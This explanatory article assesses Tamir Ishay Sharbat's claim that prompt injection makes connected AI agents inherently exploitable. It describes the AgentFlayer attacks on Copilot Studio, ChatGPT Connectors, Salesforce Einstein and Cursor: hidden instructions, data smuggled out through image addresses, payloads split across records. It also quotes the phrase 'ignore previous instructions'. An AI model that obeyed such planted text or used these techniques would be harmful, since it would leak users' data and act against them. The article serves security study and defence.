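# Tamir Ishay Sharbat's argument that prompt injection makes connected AI agents inherently exploitable

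## What does Sharbat argue?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An AI agent is a language model connected to data sources and tools, so it can also take actions such as searching a company's files or sending an email. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model carries them out. In the indirect form, the instructions are in a web page, document or message that the agent reads while working, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

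Tamir Ishay Sharbat is a security researcher at Zenity, a Tel Aviv company that sells security software for AI agents. He is also a core member of the Agentic Security Initiative at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. In August 2025, at the Black Hat USA conference in Las Vegas, he and Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks that hijacked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein, the programming tool Cursor and other products. Zenity Labs (2025), the company's research arm, announced them as "0click" attacks, meaning that they work even if the victim does nothing unwise. By September 2026, the Israeli technology site CTech listed Sharbat as Zenity's Director of Security Research.

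People take from this work the claim that connected agents are inherently exploitable. That claim combines what Sharbat wrote, what Bargury said and what Zenity says as a company, and Zenity has a financial interest in it. Gordon (2026), in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round*, described the investment as a bet that the risk lies in agents acting on their own and not in powerful models. Zenity gains if customers believe that model makers cannot fix the problem themselves, so each claim should be attributed precisely.

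### How a document can take over an agent

Sharbat described a working agent in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer: Discovery Phase of AI Agents in Copilot Studio*, published on 11 June 2025. His team used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents without writing code, to build a simplified copy of a customer service agent made by the consultancy McKinsey. The agent watches an inbox and handles customers' emails without human involvement. When an email arrives, the model receives it together with system instructions, which are the builder's standing orders. The model then makes tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding software to do something. It looks up which employee handles the account, fetches the customer's history from a Salesforce database and emails the right colleague. After each call, the software returns the result to the model as more text, and the model decides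 on the next step.

An agent is vulnerable because the builder's instructions, the customer's email and the database record all reach the model in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, and they can train the model to give the builder's instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency that no separate software checks. If the customer's email contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may treat it as one.

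Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same diagnosis in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the agency said that the usual countermeasures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

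In SQL injection, the older attack in the agency's title, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no separate channel for input. The NCSC therefore prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker can trick into using permissions the attacker lacks.

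### The premises

Sharbat set out the argument itself on 5 June 2025, in Zenity Labs' *AI Agents & 0-Click Exploits*. He began with the previous generation of assistants, such as Microsoft Copilot and Slack AI, which looked things up in company documents and answered questions. Zenity had already shown that an outsider could hijack Copilot by sending its user an email. What limited the damage was that these assistants mostly just talked. To get data out, the attacker almost always needed the user to click on something. Agents remove that limit, and from there the argument runs as follows (the numbering is not his):

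1. Language models do not reliably separate the data they process from the instructions they should follow.
2. Agents read text that outsiders can write, such as web pages and incoming mail.
3. Agents have tools, and the model decides when and how to use them.
4. Therefore anyone who can plant text where an agent will read it can gain the use of that agent's tools, without any action by its user.

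Sharbat's argument requires only that models sometimes obey planted instructions, because an attacker can rephrase and try again, and needs to succeed only once. He made this point about Microsoft's fix for Copilot Studio in his Zenity Labs post of 7 July 2025, *AgentFlayer: When AIjacking Leads to Full Data Exfiltration in Copilot Studio*, arguing that blocking one wording leaves all the others available to attackers.

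An agent's builder has the most control over the second premise. Sharbat advised builders to list the exact email addresses allowed to trigger an agent. McKinsey had allowed email from anyone. The third premise determines how much damage a hijacking can do, because the attacker gains access to whatever the builder connected to the agent.

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that no software rule or human approval step stands between the model's decision to send an email and the email going out. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025) reported Sharbat's remark at the conference that agents often have one filter on what comes in and another on what goes out to the user, but that "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". This supplies the missing premise for the agents he had attacked, but it does not show that nobody could build such a filter.

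### Three abilities, and what happens without each

Sharbat's worked example is an agent that can read the web, read some internal data sources and send email from its user's address. Suppose the user asks it to look into a supplier, and one of the pages it opens contains an attacker's instruction to summarise the internal data and email the summary to the attacker. The model treats this instruction as part of its task and makes the tool calls, which the software executes. The user asked an ordinary question, and the agent sent private data to an attacker, which security people call exfiltration.

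Taking away any one of the abilities breaks this particular theft, though each removal leaves something behind.

Cutting off an agent's web access keeps the attacker's page from reaching the model, but this protects the agent only if everything else it reads is trustworthy. That is harder to ensure than it looks, because an inbox accepts mail from strangers and a company's own database may contain text that customers typed into a form.

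An attacker can still hijack an agent that has no internal data. The agent has little worth stealing, but the attacker can send messages in the user's name, which is enough for fraud.

Without email, an attacker who hijacks the agent can still access the data but has no obvious way to get it out. Other ways out are easy to miss, however. In his account of the ChatGPT attack, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer: ChatGPT Connectors 0click Attack*, Sharbat divided the job into finding "a way in" and "a way out". The way out was an image that ChatGPT displayed from a web address containing the stolen data. His example agent has a similar weakness. It can open any web page, so an attacker can tell it to open one whose address contains the company's secrets. Its builder would have to restrict browsing as well as email. Even if the builder closes every way out, a planted instruction can still distort the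 answer that the user reads.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gave the combination its best-known name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published on 16 June 2025, eleven days after Sharbat's post. His three ingredients are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, the same three abilities Sharbat's agent has. The danger was already known by then, as Willison had helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022, and his post lists cases of data theft by this route going back to April 2023.

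Willison's trifecta is a test for data theft, and he advises against combining the three abilities, whereas Sharbat's premises apply to any tool. If an agent reads messages from customers and can edit company records but cannot send anything out, it passes Willison's test, yet an attacker can still use it to corrupt the records. The attack on Salesforce Einstein was of this kind. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, the summary of the Black Hat talk in Bargury's newsletter, the hijacked assistant replaced customers' email addresses with ones that the attacker controlled. Removing one of the three abilities is therefore a remedy for data theft but only a partial one for hijacking.

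### Soft and hard boundaries

The terms usually used with Sharbat's argument are Bargury's. In Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, Bargury called a limit a soft boundary if it depends on a model behaving or classifying correctly. Examples include training a model to ignore planted instructions, using the system instructions to ask it to ignore them, and having a second model check documents for suspicious text. These measures are also called guardrails.

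A hard boundary is a limit that ordinary software enforces, whatever the model decides. Bargury gives the example of an assistant whose component for searching company documents cannot start a web search. However persuasive an instruction in a document is, reading it will not trigger a web search.

Bargury conceded that attackers can get through hard boundaries by finding a bug in the software, and that these boundaries make agents less useful. But he argued that programmers can fix a bug and can sometimes prove that there is none, whereas some input will always get past a soft boundary because it relies on statistics. He also granted that soft boundaries stop most attacks and work in places where hard ones are not feasible.

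### Three readings of "inherently exploitable"

The word "inherent" is Bargury's too. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, quoted him as saying that the hijacking of agents is "inherent to agentic AI systems", a problem to manage and not a vulnerability that anyone can fix. The abstract of the joint talk, Black Hat's *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025), draws the same contrast between fixing and managing. Sharbat's own posts of June and July 2025 do without the word. It could mean any of three things:

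- No present model reliably resists planted instructions.
- Nobody can secure a system that has all three abilities.
- Nobody can secure a useful agent.

Sharbat's broadest statement, that "no AI agent is truly secure", supports the claim about present models. He wrote it when promising to demonstrate attacks on products from Salesforce, Microsoft and Google, and successful attacks on these products are evidence about them and others like them. His advice in July to doubt anyone who calls an agent secure supports the same claim.

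Claims about present models can go out of date. In August 2026 Willison discussed a test that Anthropic had commissioned from an outside firm. None of 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection succeeded against three of its Claude models in a coding tool that automatically determined which actions to allow. That same month Zenity (2026) reported zero-click attacks on several agents that operate web browsers, including Claude's. The NCSC's position depends less on such results because the agency bases it on how language models work in general, but the agency said only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

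The claim about systems with all three abilities is closer to the view of Willison, who wrote that people who mix and match tools can stay safe only by avoiding that combination. Bargury's phrase "inherent to agentic AI systems", taken literally, also fits this claim, since he was speaking of systems, not models. Sharbat's statement in his 11 June post that agents are not safe by design "even if you build them just right" may fit it too. His Black Hat remark about a missing filter counts against this reading, because a builder could add one.

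Whether the claim is true depends largely on what counts as having an ability. Suppose an agent reads the web and internal data but can send email only to colleagues on a fixed list. If it has all three abilities and is still fairly safe, the claim is false. But one could also say that it lacks the third, because Willison's definition covers only communication that could carry stolen data to an attacker. That definition makes the claim much harder to refute but less useful to builders, who still have to work out which channels are dangerous.

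None of these people asserted that a useful agent is impossible to secure. Bargury came closest when he complained that hard boundaries make agents less useful, but he was recommending those boundaries at the time. To prove the stronger claim, one would have to show that every limit strict enough to stop an attacker also removes what made the agent worth having. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advised that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, which rules out some agents but not others. Sharbat's advice to choose an agent's tools carefully and restrict who can trigger it makes sense only if some agents are worth running, and Zenity's business depends on the same assumption.

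## What did the AgentFlayer attacks show?

AgentFlayer covers attacks on six products. Sharbat himself wrote up the three attacks on Copilot Studio, ChatGPT and Salesforce Einstein, in enough detail that they can be treated as experiments. What each proves depends a good deal on how his team set up the target.

### Copilot Studio

Sharbat's team attacked the replica of McKinsey's customer service agent, whose inbox was open to anyone, and did not touch McKinsey's own agent. According to Mitchell, the Salesforce account behind the replica was a sandbox, or test environment, so no real customer's data leaked.

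An attacker who finds such an inbox knows nothing about the agent behind it, so the team began by asking the agent about itself. One email with planted instructions got it to reply with the names of its knowledge sources, the files its builder had given it to consult. A second, very similar email got it to list its tools. Sharbat reported for Zenity Labs that the list even included a search tool that Copilot Studio uses internally.

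Those names let the team write precise instructions. In one email, they told the agent to copy its list of customers and the employees responsible for them into a reply. The agent sent back the whole file, which had about 10 rows. Sharbat put the limit at about 100 rows per attempt. In another email, the team told the agent to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool and send them. It sent dozens of complete records, "as many as could fit into one email".

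Sharbat and Bargury described this as stealing the company's entire CRM, the database where a business keeps its customer records. The test yielded dozens of records from a sandbox. An attacker could presumably collect the rest in batches by sending more emails, but Sharbat did not report doing so.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. Four days later it paid Zenity $8,000 and rated the flaw critical. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Sharbat's team inferred from their own tests that it was mainly an injection classifier, a model that inspects incoming text and tries to block planted instructions. Sharbat insisted in his account for Zenity Labs that prompt injection was still possible. At that point his claim was a reasonable prediction rather than a result, because he gave no example of an email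 that got past the new classifier.

Bargury added in *Pwn the Enterprise* that Zenity had found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the public internet. Mitchell, passing on Zenity's warning, wrote that they all remained open to similar attacks. But neither Bargury nor Sharbat reported trying to hijack these agents, so the figure is only a count of possible targets.

### ChatGPT and Google Drive

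In 2025 OpenAI added Connectors to ChatGPT, which let it search a user's files in Google Drive, SharePoint, GitHub and other services. Sharbat went after API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to online services, which the victim in his demonstration kept in Google Drive. The attack, as he described it for Zenity Labs, runs like this:

1. The attacker hides instructions in a document, in white text too small to see.
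2. The victim uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary.
3. ChatGPT reads the hidden text, drops the summary and searches the victim's Drive for keys.
4. ChatGPT writes an answer that includes an image, and puts the keys into the image's web address.
5. The victim's browser requests the image in order to display it, and that request carries the keys to the attacker.

Sharbat's first attempt failed at the last step. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already shown that images could carry data out of ChatGPT, and OpenAI had responded by checking every image address before displaying the image. The check rejected the address of Sharbat's server. He then used an address that the check accepted, and received the keys. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions both times, and only the check, which was software outside the model, stopped the first theft.

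The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* pointed out that the attacker cannot take whole documents this way, because an image address holds little text. This limit hardly matters for stealing keys, because a key is short and may give access to much more data.

Bargury also demonstrated a longer-lasting version of the attack. ChatGPT keeps notes about its user between conversations, and a planted instruction can add to them. In one demonstration, the altered notes led ChatGPT to recommend a malicious software library when the victim later asked for code.

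OpenAI paid a bounty of $1,111. Bargury listed both this case and Copilot Studio as fixed, but he used the word narrowly, noting in brackets that the "injection we used no longer works".

### Salesforce Einstein

Salesforce had designed Einstein, the AI assistant inside its customer database, to guard against indirect prompt injection. Most agents read the results of their tool calls, but when Einstein looked something up, ordinary software showed the result directly to the user without passing it through the model. Text planted in a customer record should therefore never have influenced the model.

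In Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines*, published on 14 August 2025, Sharbat explained that the results stayed in the conversation history, which the model read when the user asked a follow-up question. An attacker could plant an instruction that took effect only when the user asked something in particular. Sharbat found that this could work even five turns after the planted text entered the conversation.

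Many companies have a public web form or support address that automatically turns a customer's message into a "case" in Salesforce, so a stranger can write into the database without logging in. The model received only the subject line of each case, which holds at most 255 characters, so the team spread their instructions over four cases. An employee then had to ask Einstein for the open cases and then about the first one, after which Einstein began replacing the email address of every customer contact. In the version Bargury showed on stage, the new addresses contained the old ones in coded form, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. The attacker could therefore tell whom each message was meant for, which made it possible to intercept a company's correspondence.

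Salesforce's Einstein cannot edit records by default. An administrator has to add that ability, which Sharbat said takes two clicks. He thought companies probably do this but gave no figures, so the number of customers at risk is unknown.

It is also unclear when the attack stopped working. Salesforce first told Zenity that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it, but gave no date for a fix. Sharbat wrote in his August post that "the attack still works". But according to *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, in the trade publication SecurityWeek, Salesforce said it had fixed "the specific issue" on 11 July. Sharbat may have written that line before July, or a variant of the attack may have survived the fix. Salesforce told Morgan only that it had added controls "designed to mitigate" the risk, according to *How Vulnerable Are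 AI Agents and Agentforce to Hijacking Attacks?*.

### The other targets

The table lists Einstein alongside the three products that Sharbat did not write up. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and companies use Jira to track tasks and bugs as "tickets".

| Product | Way in | Effect | User's part | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor with Jira | A support email that becomes a Jira ticket | Cursor collects secret keys from the developer's computer and can send them out | Asks Cursor to handle the ticket, with automatic approval of actions switched on | Called it a known issue; advised users to connect only trusted sources |
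| Salesforce Einstein | A public web form or support address | Einstein replaces customers' email addresses | Asks for open cases, then about the first one | Says it fixed the issue on 11 July 2025 |
| Google Gemini | An email or calendar invitation | Gemini gives false bank details or a phishing link | Asks an ordinary question, then acts on the answer | Closed the ticket; later said new layered defences fix this type of issue |
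| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email or calendar invitation | Copilot gives a phishing link | Asks for a summary of emails, then clicks | Closed the ticket |

Marina Simakov's account of the Cursor attack for Zenity Labs is the most informative about failed attempts. Cursor refused her first ticket on security grounds, but a reworded one got it to find a secret token in the project's files. She then placed dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer. Cursor refused several attempts to make it find them before one succeeded, and it was then ready to send them to an outside website. It did not send them because Simakov had switched off automatic approval for this test, but she expected that it would have done so with the setting on. Her result shows that a ticket can make Cursor act against its user, though in this test the theft still required the user's approval.

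Zenity told SecurityWeek that the vendors had marked every case except ChatGPT and Copilot Studio as "won't fix", but Salesforce promised a fix in its reply. Google and Salesforce have since said they dealt with the problem. In its reply of 30 June 2025, Cursor left it to users to protect themselves. Neither Bargury nor SecurityWeek reported a fix for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Other researchers soon found new ways into the same products. On 28 July 2025, 17 days after the date Salesforce gives for its earlier fix, the security firm Noma Labs told Salesforce about a weakness called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, its platform for building agents. Here too, the attacker hid instructions in a public web form, and the agent leaked customer data. Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, rated the severity 9.4 out of 10 in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data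 Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Salesforce patched it by 8 September, according to Information Security Buzz. A year later, Poireault (2026) reported more Agentforce weaknesses, named SalesBleed, in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. They also exposed customer data through prompt injection.

ChatGPT has a similar history. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes a way to get data out through the connectors, which Radware found after OpenAI had tightened its rules on links. Radware reported the method in September 2025 and OpenAI blocked it on 16 December, according to BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data*.

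In June 2026, researchers at Tenet Threat Labs showed that a fake error report sent through the bug-tracking service Sentry could hijack coding agents in much the same way as the Jira ticket. Sentry responded by blocking the specific text used in the demonstration, as Hackread's *Agentjacking* reported.

These later attacks support Sharbat's point that blocking one attack leaves others available. They used different routes, so they do not show that the AgentFlayer fixes failed.

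### Were the attacks zero-click?

In phone security, where the term is most familiar, a zero-click attack usually means one that works as soon as a message arrives, before the owner does anything. The Copilot Studio attack fits that definition because the agent acted on an incoming email and sent out the records without any user involvement.

The attacks on ChatGPT, Cursor and Einstein require someone to ask the assistant for something first, but Bargury counted them as zero-click under his own definition. In *Pwn the Enterprise* he called an attack "1click" if the user must do one ill-advised thing, such as clicking a link, and "0click" if the user has "nothing tangible they can do to protect themselves". In his view, asking for a summary does not count as a click because that is what the product is for.

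In Sharbat's own account, the victim uploads a file and asks about it. Zenity's marketing was less careful. On its page about the research, Zenity Labs defined the term as "no user interaction", but claimed this only for "several scenarios". Its press release described attacks that need "zero interaction from users". The Jerusalem Post (2025) said that an attacker could take over a ChatGPT account without the victim opening a file or performing any deliberate action.

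The ChatGPT attack may also work without the victim uploading the document. The Decoder reported that an attacker could share the document with the victim, and that a request to summarise a recent meeting might then trigger the attack. This would be worse, because the victim would never have chosen to open the file. Sharbat's write-up demonstrates only the version in which the victim uploads it.

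Bargury's definition is still useful, because a company can train its staff not to click on strange links but cannot sensibly train them not to ask an assistant about their work. However, some of his own cases fit it badly. A cautious person can decline to upload a stranger's document, and Sharbat himself called the victim "naive". A Cursor user can leave automatic approval off, a tangible protection that Simakov recommended. She also said that approving every action is exhausting, so many developers will not do it, but the protection is still available to them.

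Bargury's two categories also differ less than their labels suggest. Attackers take control of Gemini and Einstein in much the same way, when the user asks a routine question and the assistant reads planted text. Bargury classed the Gemini attack as one-click because the damage comes only when the user follows the bad advice, whereas Einstein does the damage itself.

Sharbat concluded that an outsider can gain the use of an agent's tools without any action by its user. Of these cases, only Copilot Studio demonstrates that literally. The other three show that ordinary use of the product can be enough to give an outsider this access, which is a weaker but still serious finding.

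### How much can demonstrations prove?

The main attacks almost certainly worked. Microsoft independently confirmed the Copilot Studio problem, OpenAI and Microsoft both paid for the reports, and Salesforce acknowledged the flaw in Einstein. These products were on sale, and a single successful attack is enough to show that such a product does not reliably ignore instructions from strangers.

Sharbat did not say how many times his team tried each attack or how many attempts failed. Those numbers matter because a language model can respond differently to the same text each time. The closest thing to a failure count is Simakov's mention of "several" refusals. A low success rate would be a much bigger obstacle against Einstein, where the attacker has to wait for an employee to ask the right two questions and may get only one chance, than against an open inbox that the attacker can keep emailing.

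The demonstrations are also weak evidence about agents in general, because Zenity chose its targets and published its successes. Several of the attacks depended on a permissive set-up, with an inbox open to everyone, an added ability to edit records, or automatic approval of actions. If the builder of the replica had limited the inbox to known addresses, as Sharbat advises, a stranger's email would not have triggered the agent. The attacks show that companies can easily build vulnerable agents on these platforms, but showing that every agent is vulnerable would require testing well-configured ones too.

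Some support for the broader claim came from Aim Labs, whose parent company competed with Zenity in selling AI security. In June 2025, Aim Labs had disclosed EchoLeak, a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The head of Aim Labs, Itay Ravia, called such vulnerabilities "intrinsic" and predicted more of them in popular agents, according to Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data*. Discoveries over the following year proved him right about that. But he also blamed a poor understanding of "the need for guardrails", which sounds more like a fault developers could fix than an intrinsic one.

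None of this research measures how often criminals use the technique. Google told SecurityWeek in August 2025 that prompt injection was rarely seen in real attacks. But the following summer, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. So attackers now consider the method worth trying on the open web, though these pages don't show how many agents have paid.

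## Can better models and filters solve the problem?

Sharbat does not think better models and filters can solve the problem. He explained that Microsoft's new classifier had not made Copilot Studio agents safe because an attacker whose wording is blocked can switch to another language or tone, or hide the request inside a harmless topic. In his account for Zenity Labs, he compared this to antivirus software, where nobody considers malware fixed because one more sample has been added to the deny list of known bad files.

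David C, the technical director who wrote the NCSC's article on prompt injection, gave developers the same warning. A filter might block any text containing "ignore previous instructions", but he wrote that there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack" to get past it.

This argument is decisive against a deny list, but it needs another step to work against a classifier. A classifier generalises from examples, so it can flag wordings that were not in its training data, much as a spam filter catches new spam. It could handle infinitely many planted instructions if they all shared a recognisable feature, but they may not. The same sentence, "Please send the updated customer list to Dana", is a normal request if the user's manager wrote it and an attack if a stranger did. A filter strict enough to block such sentences would also block much of the mail the agent is meant to handle.

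Bargury's objection applies to every soft boundary, including trained models. He wrote for Zenity Labs that "there will always be a counter-example". In his view, a system that is right most of the time is working as intended when it is occasionally wrong, so such a bypass is not a bug. But he wrote that hackers "don't care about what happens most of the time".

Bargury asserted this without proving it. Even if he is right, agents could still be secure in practice if the inputs that get through were hard enough to find. Some guess will open any password-protected account, but a long password is safe because finding that guess would take too long. The practical question is how hard those inputs are to find, and how much harder developers can make it.

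### The case for training and filters

Bargury himself gave the opposing argument, though without much conviction. AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, which could solve anything and so could presumably enforce a soft boundary strictly. Scores on the relevant benchmarks were already rising. He also showed ChatGPT refusing to store a malicious memory that he had planted in a Google Drive document.

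The case does not depend on artificial general intelligence, however. Employees read messages from strangers all day, and nobody can prove that they will never fall for one. Companies trust them with data anyway, because careful people are rarely fooled. OpenAI argued along these lines in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), comparing prompt injection to scams and saying that it wants users to be able to trust an agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

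Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that can click and type for the user. To protect the agent, OpenAI trained a language model to attack it, rewarding successful attacks. The attacking model proposes an instruction to plant, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its hidden reasoning. The attacking model then revises the instruction and tries again several times. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked, then repeats the process.

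One attack found this way used an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI hopes to find such attacks before outsiders do, since outsiders cannot see the agent's reasoning and have less computing power.

Training of this kind has an advantage over a hard boundary, because an agent that has learned to ignore planted instructions can still open any web page and read any email. Filters are also easy to add to an existing product. Neither training nor filters require the developer to know in advance which tools a customer will connect.

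The laboratories do not rely on any one of these measures. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted. He also described combining model training, probes that look for signs of injection and Claude Code's auto mode, which decides which actions to allow. According to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, he said that together these bring the success rate of attacks down to "~0".

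Google described five layers of defence in June 2025: classifiers, reminders to the model to stick to the user's task, removal of suspicious links and images, requests for user confirmation, and warnings to users. A year later, its Workspace staff were still presenting a "multi-layered" defence, according to the Stanford Security Lab's conference programme (2026).

Only some of these layers are soft boundaries in Bargury's sense. If ordinary software holds an email until the user approves it, a planted instruction cannot make the software skip that step. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, advised in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that security "should not rely on detection alone". It also doubted that hard limits by themselves would leave agents useful enough. So the industry holds that soft boundaries are necessary but does not claim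 that they suffice.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of such defences. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so Zenity's commercial interest does not affect the result. They attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model.

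Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but they often tested against a fixed collection of old attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defences they tested. In their search attack, a language model wrote variations on a planted instruction, software scored each one, and the best became the starting point for the next round. They also trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and held an online contest with more than 500 people.

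The results were dismal for the defences:

- **Instructions to the model.** One defence, Spotlighting, marks which text the model should trust. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the search attack more than 95% of the time.
- **Training.** MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist planted instructions. Its success rate for attackers went from 2% to 96%.
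- **Injection classifiers.** The search attack beat three of the four more than 90% of the time, including Google's Model Armor. The fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.
- **Hidden checks.** MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the document probably caused it. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about this check, and 95% when it could exploit the details.

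One planted instruction that got past a classifier resembled a routine office notice, saying that a new company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain file. Nasr and colleagues concluded that detectors could not flag such text without blocking many more innocent documents, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. This supplies the missing step in Sharbat's argument and weakens the claim that filters reduce usefulness only slightly.

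Stacking several filters did not solve the problem either. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The conditions favoured the attackers. They had ample computing power, and their search attack on the classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each try, which a stranger emailing a company's agent would not see. The percentages therefore show what a well-equipped attacker can achieve after a search, not the chance that any one email works. Nasr and colleagues defended this set-up by making the same distinction as in the password example. They argued that a defence may legitimately depend on an attack needing too much computing power, as encryption does, but not if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

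Nasr and colleagues left open the possibility that models can be made robust. They noted that image-recognition models have become meaningfully more robust through a kind of training in which developers generate fresh attacks and optimise them against the model as it changes. Even then, the protection covers only the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's work on Atlas resembles this method much more than it resembles the training-based defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, so their results do not refute it.

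### Success rates in 2026

Developers now publish some prompt-injection success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from such reports, as covered by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026), The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. All the models are versions of Anthropic's Claude except OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan is a security firm that tests models by attacking them.

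| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, without safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 (February) | The same | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Web browser, with extended reasoning | Rate per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
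| Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41%, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8 | Digital Applied |
| Opus 5 (July) | Web browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

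This is real progress. The fall from 31.5% to 0.5% when Anthropic switched on its safeguards is good evidence that soft boundaries help. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier responded to AgentFlayer by writing that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". A year later he published a post titled *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

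But a success rate depends on the setting and the attacks used as much as on the model. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in one coding test and a very poor one when it operated a computer through the screen. The later Opus 4.8 let through 2.09% of adaptive attacks on coding. Anthropic's newer model is unlikely to have been worse at this, so its coding test was probably harder. OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. Its automated attacker succeeded only about 0.05% of the time when it posed as the user, but about 75 times as often when it hid instructions in content that the agent read. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI had reported only on attacks in connectors that it already knew about, according to VentureBeat.

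A test in which every attack fails can still leave a real risk undetected. The outside firm tried 720 attacks on Claude models in a coding tool, and none succeeded. Even if those attempts were a fair random sample of what attackers will do, the result would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. They are not a random sample, because a real attacker looks for whatever the testers missed.

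Independent attackers have found such gaps. In July, *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported ten experiments in which planted content could still get Fable 5 to run untrusted code in Claude Code, although the model was probably more robust than Opus 4.8. In August, an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode worked 80% of the time, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (SnipVote, 2026), an AI-written digest of a post by Willison. If the 80% figure is right, Cherny's "~0" holds for the attacks Anthropic had tried but not for auto mode in general.

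New models also don't always improve in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explained that the model had become more likely to obey malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves. People paste in emails and web pages they did not write, so attackers can reach the model this way too.

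### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a developer reduces the chance per attempt to 0.1%, that figure falls to about 10%. But emails cost almost nothing to send, and an attacker who sends 1,000 instead of 100 again has about a 63% chance.

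Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates can be well below those this formula gives. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's figures for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases after 10 tries and in 63% after 100, compared with the 38% and 99% expected if attempts at that rate were independent.

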